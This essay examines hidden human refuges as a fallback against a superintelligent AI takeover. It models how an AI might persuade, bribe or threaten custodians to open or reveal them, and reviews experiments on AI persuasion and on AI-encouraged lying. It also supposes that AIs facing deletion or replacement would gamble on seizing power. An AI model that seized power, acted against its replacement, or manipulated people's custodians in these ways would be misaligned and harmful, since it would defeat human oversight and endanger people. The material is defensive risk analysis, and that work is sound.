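Better safeguards take time to build, and there may not be much. RAND's short research summary *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that societies must develop crisis tools long before the crisis. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. No country could protect all its power stations, waterworks, weapons and self-driving cars by then.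 Finishing one mine is a much smaller job, although it would still be optimistic to expect to find the site, stock it and train two hundred people within a year.

A superintelligence might also discover science that makes the defences irrelevant. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that even an AI with a better understanding of physics very likely wouldn't overturn the laws people already know. That supports relying on, say, the energy needed to lift a tonne of rock. But the residents could still fail to foresee a way to breach their mine that known physics allows. Similarly, the builders of medieval castles were right about the weight of stone, but they had never heard of high explosives.

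RAND allows for these doubts. Vermeer and Heitzenrater write that safeguards "might" be sufficient, and that researchers still have to turn the limits into working protocols and test them. RAND also asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence. This work gives a reason to doubt that a reserve must fail, but RAND does not present it as proof that one would hold.

### Announcing a reserve or hiding it

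Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience, and governments' readiness to order blackouts, will deter an AI by making its plans more uncertain. He adds that the threat must be credible and can only work on an AI that is deliberately trying to take control. A threat can't prevent a failure that nobody intends, such as a chain reaction among trading programs.

A reserve that the AI doesn't know about can't deter it, so the usual compromise is to announce that reserves exist but hide their locations. Navies do this with ballistic missile submarines, which an enemy knows are at sea and can't destroy first because it can't find them. But a submarine can retaliate within the hour, whereas the threat from a reserve in a mine is only that some engineers may come out in twenty years and start rebuilding. A submarine's position is also soon out of date, while a mine's location remains useful to the AI once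 it is revealed, because the mine can't move.

The announcement must also be believable, since a government with no reserves could say the same thing. A government that does have them could support its claim by publishing budgets, naming contractors or letting inspectors visit, but each of these gives the AI a lead. Bluffing about the number of sites is safer for the residents. If the government announces twenty sites and staffs three, the AI has to consider all twenty, and there is nobody to capture in the other seventeen. This works only if the AI can't read the true list and the empty sites look occupied from outside.

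A government may not have to choose strictly between secrecy and deterrence, because an AI trained on public text has probably read about refuges already. It would know that Jebari proposed secret ones in 2014, and it could suspect that some government had built them. That suspicion would provide a little of the deterrent effect without any announcement. A government could then say nothing and concentrate on hiding locations, supplies and names.

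Whether to go further depends on how likely the announcement is to deter the AI. If the announcement prevents a takeover, the reserve is never needed, but if it fails, it has alerted the AI to a reserve it might otherwise have missed. The government cannot take back that information once the AI has decided to attack. An AI might even attack sooner if it learned that a large programme of reserves would be ready in three years.

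Two other RAND papers discuss resilience against rival nations. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it avoids disaster on the way to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as part of national competition. Governments have decades of practice at signalling to one another and guessing what the other side fears, but nobody has that experience with a hostile AI, so Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience would deter one rests on reasoning alone.

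### When the added cost changes the AI's choice

Suppose that an AI gets *W* if it takes over, nothing if it tries and fails, and *B* if it carries on without trying. It does better by trying when

*q* > *B* / *W*

where *q* is its chance of success. If carrying on is worth half as much as winning, the AI needs better than even odds. Measures that cut its chance from 52 percent to 48 percent would stop it. Measures that cut its chance from 95 percent to 91 percent are just as large and would change nothing.

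Deterrence works best on an AI that has something to lose by acting. If an AI expects its developers to delete it next week, *B* is close to zero, so it has a reason to try at almost any odds. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks that AIs that know people will soon replace them may take significant risks, even after resilience measures have removed the easiest paths to power.

In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the ideal case, in which an AI has no option with a non-trivial chance of leading to takeover, so preventing one doesn't depend on the AI's motives. He thinks the strongest reason to consider this unrealistic for a superintelligence is the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater are in effect relying on that hypothesis being false. A reserve can't prove them right, because an AI could take over every government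 on the surface without going near the mine.

The mine therefore hardly affects *q*, but it can make winning slightly less valuable by leaving some chance that people come back later. If the AI puts that chance at one percent and would then lose everything, *W* falls by one percent, and the probability of winning it needs rises from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. This would matter only if the AI were already almost indifferent between its options. A hundred well-supplied reserves might have a larger effect, especially if the AI couldn't tell how many there were.

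How much an attack on the mine would strain the AI depends mostly on its resources. An AI with fifty robots that sends ten of them to the mine diverts a fifth of its force, while one with fifty million could send ten thousand and divert only 0.02 percent. Exposure also becomes less dangerous once the AI has won. While armies and rival AIs are still fighting it, a clumsy attack could reveal which officials it has won over and where it keeps its machines, but after its victory nobody is left to use that information. An AI whose victory is still in doubt might therefore leave the residents alone and come back for them later, when an attack would take almost none of its resources and carry almost no risk.

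## What simple models of custody and delay show

Critics say the mine's isolation must eventually fail and defenders say it would still provide a delay, but neither side estimates how likely failure is or how long the delay would last. Three small models can show which quantities matter most. All their inputs are invented, including the chance that a custodian gives in, so the results below are not forecasts. Experiments have measured how often weaker persuaders succeed, but nobody can run one with a superintelligence.

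### Twenty custodians and one door

Suppose twenty custodians have a say over the mine's door. Each has a 10% chance per year of yielding to the AI's persuasion, bribes or threats, independently of the others.

If any one of them can open the door, it stays shut only when all twenty hold out. One person holds out with probability 0.9, so all twenty do with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The AI therefore gets in with probability

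1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If any three of the twenty people can open the door together, it stays shut when two or fewer yield. The probability that nobody yields is 0.9^20, or 0.12. The probability that exactly one person yields is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19, or 0.27. There are 190 possible pairs, so the probability that exactly two yield is 190 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^18, or 0.29. These add up to 0.68, so the AI gets in with probability 0.32.

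If three named people must all agree, the AI cannot substitute anyone else for one who refuses. If each has a 0.1 probability of agreeing, independently of the others, the probability that all three agree is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

The change of procedure cuts the risk by a factor of almost 900, but only for the door. Custodians can also reveal where the mine is, and none of them needs a colleague's consent to do that. If all twenty know the location, the chance that at least one gives it away remains 0.88, whichever rule governs the door.

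Requiring three named people also means that nobody can open the door properly if one of them dies. If each has a 2 percent chance of dying in a year, there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one will be dead within ten years. The government could appoint five keyholders and let any three of them open the door, but that raises the AI's chance from 0.001 to about 0.009.

### One argument that sways everyone

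Now add a 5 percent chance that the AI finds a single argument that convinces every custodian, perhaps a forged all-clear or a plea on behalf of starving children outside. The door then opens for that reason with probability 0.05, and the earlier calculation applies in the remaining 95 percent of cases. For the three named keyholders this gives

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

| Who can open the door | Custodians yield separately | With a 5% chance that one argument sways everyone |
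|---|---|---|
| Any one of twenty | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any three of twenty | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Three named people, all agreeing | 0.001 | 0.051 |

The shared argument hardly matters under the loosest rule, because the door would probably open without it. Under the strictest rule, it accounts for about 98 percent of the risk. Adding keyholders no longer helps much, since a fourth would lower the risk only from 0.051 to 0.050, and a hundred could not bring it below 0.05. Under Jebari's majority rule, with 200 residents who otherwise yield independently, practically all the risk would come from the shared argument.

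This is common-cause failure, a long-standing problem in machines that carry spare parts. Reliability engineers usually measure it with Karl Fleming's beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Beta is the share of each part's failure rate that comes from events that knock out the whole group, rather than from isolated failures. Spare parts protect only against isolated failures.

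Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each had a 0.1 probability of failing and their failures were independent, the probability that all ten would fail together would be one in ten billion. If they always failed in the same conditions, that probability would be 0.1, and nine of the ten would add no protection. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions, even if it is more likely to fail.

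The mine's designers could follow that advice by adding a time lock that nobody can override. Suppose the lock fails one time in five, twice as often as a keyholder, but for mechanical reasons unrelated to persuasion. It would cut the risk from 0.051 to about 0.010, whereas the fourth keyholder barely reduced it. However, because nobody could override the lock, it would also keep the residents inside during a fire.

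The 5 percent chance of a universally convincing argument is the least certain input, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If the chance is 1 percent, the three-keyholder figure is 0.011, and if it is 20 percent, 0.20. Engineers have similar trouble with ordinary machinery. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), they generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together. Nobody has good figures for how often custodians facing a superintelligence would fail, either individually or together.

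### Ten years of recruiting, and more guards

The numbers so far cover one year. If each year starts afresh, the three named keyholders, without any shared argument, let the AI in with probability 1 − 0.999^10, or about 0.01, over ten years. But a keyholder who takes a bribe in the second year may still be willing to help the AI in the ninth. If keyholders stay recruited once they yield, each is recruited within ten years with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and all three are recruited with probability 0.65^3, or about 0.28. An AI that can keep its recruits is nearly thirty times as likely to get in as one that has to win over all three in the same year.

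Replacing the keyholders every year would bring the risk back down, provided the AI had not already reached the replacements.

The ten-year risk also depends on what the 5 percent means. If the AI gets a fresh 5 percent chance each year, and the keyholders otherwise start afresh each year, the risk is about 41 percent. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that such an argument exists at all, and the AI would find it in the first year, the risk is only about 6 percent.

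Each guard added at the mine is another person the AI could recruit. Increasing the number of custodians from twenty to forty raises the chance that at least three yield in a year from 0.32 to 0.78. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a similar warning about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, when many experts were calling for more guards after the attacks of September 2001. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

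Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes a simulation based on Sagan's ideas. In the simulation, managers hire more guards whenever security falls short of their target, but their capacity to supervise guards stays the same, so each guard becomes more likely to be an infiltrator. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches the target. The managers then hire more guards, which makes security worse.

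Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can handle a traitor better. Five guards facing three attackers are in serious trouble if one of the five changes sides, but twenty guards are not. A larger force can also keep two people present at every critical task, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three. In the model, the mine can therefore have more guards without more keyholders.

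Bunn's reply also shows how much the results of simple models depend on the formula chosen. Sagan had assumed that guards slack off when they have company, so that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If a lone guard is 75 percent effective, a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, and the force never became useless. He could not determine from public data which formula was closer to the truth.

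### Four mines instead of one

The second model replaces separate custodians with separate sites. Suppose the hazard rate for a mine is 0.2 a year. To find the chance that it lasts five years, divide them into sixty months. The chance of losing the mine in any one month is about 0.2/12, so it survives all sixty with probability (1 − 0.2/12)^60, or 0.365. Shorter and shorter intervals bring the answer to

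*e*^(−*ht*) = *e*^(−0.2 × 5) ≈ 0.37

where *h* is the hazard rate, *t* the number of years and *e* about 2.718.

The probability that all four independent mines fall within five years is (1 − 0.37)^4, or 0.16, so at least one survives with probability 0.84, compared with 0.37 for a single mine. This gain shrinks over longer periods, and the chance that at least one of the four survives twenty years is only about 0.07.

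With four mines standing, the total hazard is 0.8 a year, so the AI takes 1.25 years on average to eliminate the first. The next takes 1.7 years, the third 2.5 and the last 5. Eliminating all four takes 10.4 years on average, about twice the average life of one mine. With eight mines, it would take only 13.6 years.

Now suppose that half of each mine's hazard comes from something they share, for example a list in the ministry with all four addresses. The 0.2 splits into a shared 0.1 and a separate 0.1, which is a beta factor of one half. For any mine to survive, the shared event must not happen, and at least one mine must also escape its own hazard:

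*e*^(−0.5) × [1 − (1 − *e*^(−0.5))^4] ≈ 0.61 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59

The chance of still having a mine after five years falls from 0.84 to 0.59. Digging more mines can't raise it above 0.61, the chance that the list stays secret. Reducing the shared part of the hazard works better. If only a quarter of each mine's hazard is shared and the total stays at 0.2, the chance that at least one of four mines survives is 0.72, higher than any number of mines could reach before.

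Baker, Shah and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about copies of computer data in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*. They find that extra copies add little reliability unless the copies are independent in location, management and equipment. In their example, the September 2001 attacks destroyed a data centre, and its backup across the river took over correctly. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the backup, and eventually it could not keep running without them.

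Data have a large advantage over mines because a surviving copy can quickly replace a lost one. How much this helps depends on whether someone notices the loss. In one calculation by Baker and colleagues, a pair of disks has a 79 percent chance of losing data within fifty years if nobody checks for hidden damage, but a 0.8 percent chance if someone checks three times a year. The 0.8 percent rises to 7.8 percent assuming that a first fault makes a second ten times as likely.

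A mine can also have hidden faults, such as seed that no longer sprouts or a keyholder the AI has already bribed. Regular inspections might catch either. But if the same inspectors visit all four mines, they know every location and can carry the same forged order to each, so the inspections add to the risk that all four fail together. Baker and colleagues found a milder version of this in offline storage, where handling the copies to check them can damage several at once. They also warn that offline copies may remain vulnerable to insiders, and that the damage can go unnoticed for longer.

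### When delay is worth having

The third model gives the chance that the reserve outlasts the AI. Each year, something may stop the AI, at rate *r*, or the reserve may fall, at rate *h*. Governments might cut the AI's power, a rival AI might defeat it, or, if it depends on people to repair its machines, it might run out of people willing to do so.

Call the chance that the AI stops first *P*, and consider a very short time Δ. The AI stops during it with probability *r*Δ, in which case the reserve has succeeded. The reserve falls with probability *h*Δ, in which case it has failed. Otherwise nothing has changed, and the chance of eventual success is still *P*. So

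*P* = *r*Δ + (1 − *r*Δ − *h*Δ)*P*

Subtracting the *P* terms and dividing by Δ leaves

*P* = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

With *r* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.2, the reserve outlasts the AI with probability 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. Halving the hazard, *h*, or doubling the chance of stopping the AI, *r*, raises this to one third, because the probability depends only on the ratio between the two rates. A government with limited money should therefore spend it on whichever rate it can change by the larger proportion.

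If *r* is zero, *P* is zero no matter how strong the walls are. Delay therefore helps recovery only if something may stop or weaken the AI while the reserve is still intact.

Guards at nuclear sites work on the same principle. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, an adversary can eventually defeat any barrier, and barriers exist to give a response time to begin. Delay helps the response only if it comes after the attack is first detected. The mine differs in that the response that matters to it may already be happening a thousand kilometres away. Its walls can therefore help before anyone detects an attack on them, as long as somebody is fighting the AI.

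The residents could try to raise *r* themselves, say by sending out engineers to help cut the AI's power, but this would also attract attention. If going out raised *r* from 0.05 to 0.08 and *h* from 0.2 to 0.4, their chance of outlasting the AI would fall from 0.2 to about 0.17. They should go out only if they expect to raise the AI's risk by a larger proportion than their own.

Resistance outside may also end. Suppose *r* is 0.05 for three years and then drops to zero because the AI has beaten everyone who could stop it. The chance that either event happens within three years is 1 − *e*^(−0.25 × 3), or 0.53. The AI's defeat comes first in one-fifth of those cases, so the chance of that outcome is about 0.11.

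| Chance of stopping the AI | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0 (nobody can breach the reserve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year, for ever | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.05 a year for three years, then none | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the hazard raises the chance of success by thirteen percentage points if the resistance lasts forever, but by less than two if it lasts three years. In the three-year case, even a mine that could never be breached would raise the chance only to 0.14. If people have only a short time to stop the AI, a government gains more by helping them than by strengthening the mine.

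### Assumptions a superintelligence would break

All three models treat the AI somewhat like a natural hazard, which does not look for weaknesses in a defense. Bunn notes that a security system is harder to build than a system that only has to withstand accidents, because intelligent people may think of an attack that its designers did not. A system that had to withstand a superintelligence would presumably be even harder to build.

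The assumption that failures are independent is the first to break down against a superintelligence. It may hold fairly well for a human criminal who approaches the keyholders one at a time with a different bribe for each. But a superintelligence could test arguments on millions of people outside until it found one that hardly anyone resisted, then use it on every keyholder. It could also look for weaknesses common to the four mines, which would therefore matter more than their share of ordinary accidents suggests. The AI still has to reach the keyholders, though, so cutting off contact with even one of the three might protect the reserve more than adding several others.

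It is no safer to assume that failure rates are constant. Baker and colleagues use constant rates for disks because they are the simplest choice, and call the resulting failures memoryless. If mines failed this way, one that had lasted ten years would be as likely to survive the next year as it was to survive its first. But an AI learns and builds machines in the meantime, which can raise the hazard. If the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and doubles every year, it adds up to 6.2 over five years, and a mine's chance of surviving them is 0.2 percent, compared with 37 percent at a constant rate of 0.2. Four independent mines would then have less than a 1 percent chance of leaving a survivor.

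The hazard can also seem to fall the longer the residents survive. Suppose they initially think the AI is equally likely to be weak, with a hazard of 0.05 a year, or strong, with a hazard of 0.5. If it has not reached them after five years, they can put the chance that it is weak at about 90 percent, because a strong AI would probably have reached them by then. This reasoning fails if a strong AI is waiting for them to come out, because they should then expect five quiet years from a strong AI too. The IAEA cautions that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that its defences have deterred anyone.

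Finally, *r* and *h* are probably linked, since an AI that is hard to stop is probably also good at breaking into mines. Suppose the reserve is equally likely to face a weak AI, with *r* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.05, or a strong one, with *r* = 0.01 and *h* = 0.5. It outlasts the weak AI with probability 0.8 and the strong one with probability 0.02. The average is 0.41, but almost all of it comes from the weak AI.

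## Experiments on persuading and bribing people

The models of the mine depend on how often custodians give in, which could only be guessed. In related work, researchers have measured how far present-day AIs can change people's opinions and behaviour in a short conversation. Others have measured how readily people lie for small sums, alone or in pairs.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political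 topic.

The human persuaders were experienced and well supported. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

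| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

In the main analysis, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

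The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used about 54 percent more checkable claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked better. It normally wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could deliver.

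This suggests that any reserve that has to keep some contact with the outside could take the easy precaution of accepting only short messages at long intervals. A limit of fifty words a month would remove the advantage the AI had in these conversations. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, and a superintelligence might choose its fifty words much better.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

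### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), an earlier and much larger study, looked at what makes some AIs more persuasive than others. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models that the researchers told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling and appeals to moral values worked less well than facts.

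The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a participant's mind the most. Using the reply it ranked highest each time raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger model. An AI at large could practise in the same way on far more people, but the gain in this experiment was a few points, and it was smaller still for the most advanced models.

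In these experiments, giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This bears on a concern that critics of reserves might raise, that an AI would study each custodian's file to find the words that work on that person. The information covered things such as age, politics and the participant's reasons for holding a view, but not debts, affairs or a sick child, so the result is only weak evidence about blackmail.

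Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent when it was told to use another approach. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be wrong, compared with an average of 16 percent.

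False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments, the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether the participant felt that the persuader had lied. A custodian therefore shouldn't expect to recognise a hostile message by its mistakes, and the residents of a sealed mine couldn't look anything up.

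### Fading opinions and real actions

The effects faded over time. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team followed up with 2,782 participants from the later opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the donors received a second £1 about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

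This bears on the ten-year figure for the three keyholders, which was much worse on the assumption that a keyholder who yields once stays recruited. That assumption looks too pessimistic for a keyholder whom the AI has only persuaded. Someone persuaded in March that the door should open might well have changed her mind by December, so the AI would have to persuade all three at about the same time or keep talking to them. The assumption is more plausible for a keyholder who has taken a bribe, because the AI can threaten to expose him. It also doesn't help that persuasion fades if one person can open the door alone on the day she is convinced.

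Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could change attitudes and behaviour in a study of 14,779 people. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour.

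So there is no way to convert a 13-point change of opinion into a probability that a custodian would open a door. Signing a petition or giving 21p to a children's charity is also legal and quick, and most people approve of it, whereas a custodian would have to break a promise and perhaps endanger everyone she lives with.

### Advice to lie for money

Taking a bribe usually means doing something one knows to be wrong. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether advice from an AI makes that easier. The researchers asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number, and paid them 50p per point, so a one earned 50p and a six earned £3. Honest participants would have reported 3.5 on average.

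| What participants read first | Average report |
|---|---|
| No advice | 3.98 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 |
| AI advice to lie | 4.59 |
| Human advice to lie | 4.58 |
| AI advice to lie, with a note that an AI wrote it | 4.61 |

The AI's advice to lie worked as well as a person's, and knowing its source made no difference. Participants who had to guess whether a person or an AI had written their advice did no better than chance. The AI was GPT-J, a small model even at the time, and it had no instructions to be as convincing as possible.

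The money was on offer anyway and the AI supplied only encouragement, so this wasn't strictly bribery. Participants who read advice to lie also rated lying as more common and more justifiable than those who read advice to be honest did. An AI that wanted to corrupt a keyholder would presumably offer both a bribe and a reason to think it acceptable to take it, for example that the government had abandoned the mine and the keyholder's family needed the money.

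The stakes were tiny. Only one participant in ten was paid for the die roll, so an extra point was worth 5p on average, and the advice led people to claim about 3p more than they otherwise would have. Nobody could catch them, and only the research budget lost money. These results don't show that a keyholder would accept a million pounds, because she would be risking two hundred lives, including her own. Real bribery and espionage cases are a better guide to what people do for large sums.

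In this experiment, the honest advice, a short text in favour of honesty, had no effect on the people who read it. That result may matter more to a reserve, because a government might hope to strengthen its custodians with an oath or regular talks about duty. An oath that people take in front of their neighbours might do more, but the experiment gives no reason to rely on it.

### Two people who gain from the same lie

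A rule that two people must act together relies on the second to stop the first, or at least report him. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied what happens when both gain from cheating. Students played twenty rounds in pairs. In each round, the first student rolled a die in private and reported a number, then the second saw that number, rolled another die in private and reported the result. If the two reports matched, each student earned that number in euros; otherwise neither earned anything.

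Pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent of rounds, compared with the roughly 17 percent expected from honest reporting. Students who played both parts, rolling and reporting twice, claimed matches in 55 percent, so having a partner led to more lying. When the second student instead earned a fixed €1 per round, reported matches fell to 41.5 percent. Fixing the first student's pay had nearly the same effect, although only the second student could decide whether the numbers matched.

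Partners also tended to be dishonest together. In five of the twenty pairs, the first student reported a six every time, and in ten pairs, the second student reported a match every time. If those two habits had been unrelated, about one pair in eight would have shown both (0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125). Instead, one pair in four did, because all five students who always reported a six had a partner who always reported a match. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared when Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain, and doubling the payments there didn't change how much people lied.

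In the custody models, keyholders might yield together because one argument swayed them all. These pairs show another reason. Someone who sees a partner cheating openly may take it as permission. An AI could encourage this by offering two keyholders equal shares of a bribe, payable only if both turn their keys.

The mine's managers can't remove that incentive by fixing the keyholders' pay, because the AI decides what the bribe is. But they could make it harder for one keyholder to influence another. In the experiment, the second student always knew what the first had reported. Keyholders who lived apart and decided without hearing each other's answers would at least have to guess whether a partner was willing. Weisel and Shalvi also found weak evidence that paying students an extra £2 a round, whatever they reported, reduced lying, and they suggest that a decent basic salary might help.

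But the experiment probably exaggerates how easily keyholders would collude. The students had no way to report a partner and little reason to do so. A keyholder whose partner suggests colluding can tell the rest of the crew, and she has good reason to, because she would be inside when the door opened. A second keyholder can therefore still be useful, as long as the betrayal would harm her and she has someone to tell.

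### Warning people beforehand

Two recent experiments suggest that a short warning can cut an AI's influence roughly in half. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI that tried to change their political views, some participants read a paragraph explaining that AIs can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48 percent, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60 percent. Also telling people which way the AI would argue made no detectable further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

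How well a warning protects people from persuasion depends on what it discloses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was campaigning for a policy. Without any notice, the chatbot shifted their opinions by 12.6 points. With a prominent label saying that the content came from an AI, the shift was about the same, at 13.1 points. Nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

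Custodians would start with a much stronger warning than this, because a hostile AI is the reason for the mine. But they would have to stay wary for years, whereas participants read the warning just before the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of a notice may weaken as people get used to it. Their notice also truthfully stated the chatbot's goal. A real attack would come with no such notice, and a keyholder might believe that she was hearing from her brother.

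Half of the effect would still remain, and a crew that became too suspicious might ignore the real all-clear. Orchinik and Rand want further research on whether warnings can make people better at telling honest AIs from manipulative ones, which their own experiments did not test. With the printed list of codes, residents wouldn't have to make that judgement about official messages.

A more demanding kind of training has people practise against weakened versions of the arguments they may later face. The psychologist William McGuire proposed this in 1961 and called it inoculation. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 review by Banas and Rains found that it works in many settings and the resistance carries over to arguments the training didn't cover. That would be valuable for a reserve, since nobody can predict which argument a superintelligence would use. The mine's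 managers could have present-day AIs spend a few weeks trying to talk the keyholders into opening the door, and replace anyone who agreed. This would be better practice than a lecture, though a keyholder who can resist a present-day AI might still give in to a better one.

### The AI-box games

Long before language models could hold such a conversation, people role-played one in the AI-box game. One player pretends to be a confined AI, and the other is a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. On his website, Yudkowsky describes two games from 2002 in which he played the AI and promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 or $20 if the gatekeeper didn't release him. *AI-Box Experiment*, an online history of the game, records five early games, of which the AI side won three.

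The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what worked. In *shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes a reader who suspected that the games were fake. Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage claims one win as the AI and another as the gatekeeper.

The rules make the games a poor model of the mine. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release by trickery doesn't count. That leaves out much of what an AI might try on a custodian. But the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours, while a custodian can hang up. A handful of games among interested volunteers shows that some people will give in to a clever human, which few people would dispute.

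### How custodians differ from volunteers

These results apply only to people the AI can contact, such as the minister in the capital or recruits who haven't moved in yet. A government might make such people harder to persuade by selecting those who are stubborn, contented and hard to impress. The participants in these experiments had volunteered to chat with strangers about politics, and most of them probably didn't care deeply about the proposals. But the benefit of vetting would probably be limited, since the AI beat human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined. Its lead was only a little smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

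People are probably harder to talk out of a promise to keep a door shut than out of an opinion about housing policy, especially if they live behind the door. But the experiments didn't test people who had spent six years underground or had a daughter outside whom the AI could threaten. A lonely or frightened custodian may want a message to be true far more than any participant did. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and an AI could send its message through a real relative who believed it.

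An AI would also have more time than in the experiments, which measured one conversation of ten or fifteen minutes. It could talk to a minister every day for a year, perhaps as the assistant that drafts her letters. Hackenburg's team would like others to test whether repeated conversations increase the effect, or at least stop it from fading.

No experiment can show what a superintelligence would achieve. If the 2025 trend held, a model trained with a thousand times more computing power would gain less than 5 points, making it more persuasive but hardly irresistible. But the trend comes from models that persuaded people mostly by supplying more facts, and a superintelligence might find a different method. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication in which there are hard limits on how much anyone can change another person's mind. If those theories are right, some custodians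 might hold out against any argument.

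## What AI agents and robots have been observed to do

AI agents have already tried to get help from strangers, though nobody had asked the agents to do so. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by browsing websites, writing code and sending messages. Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, the strangers hadn't volunteered, and at least one was responsible for keeping something out.

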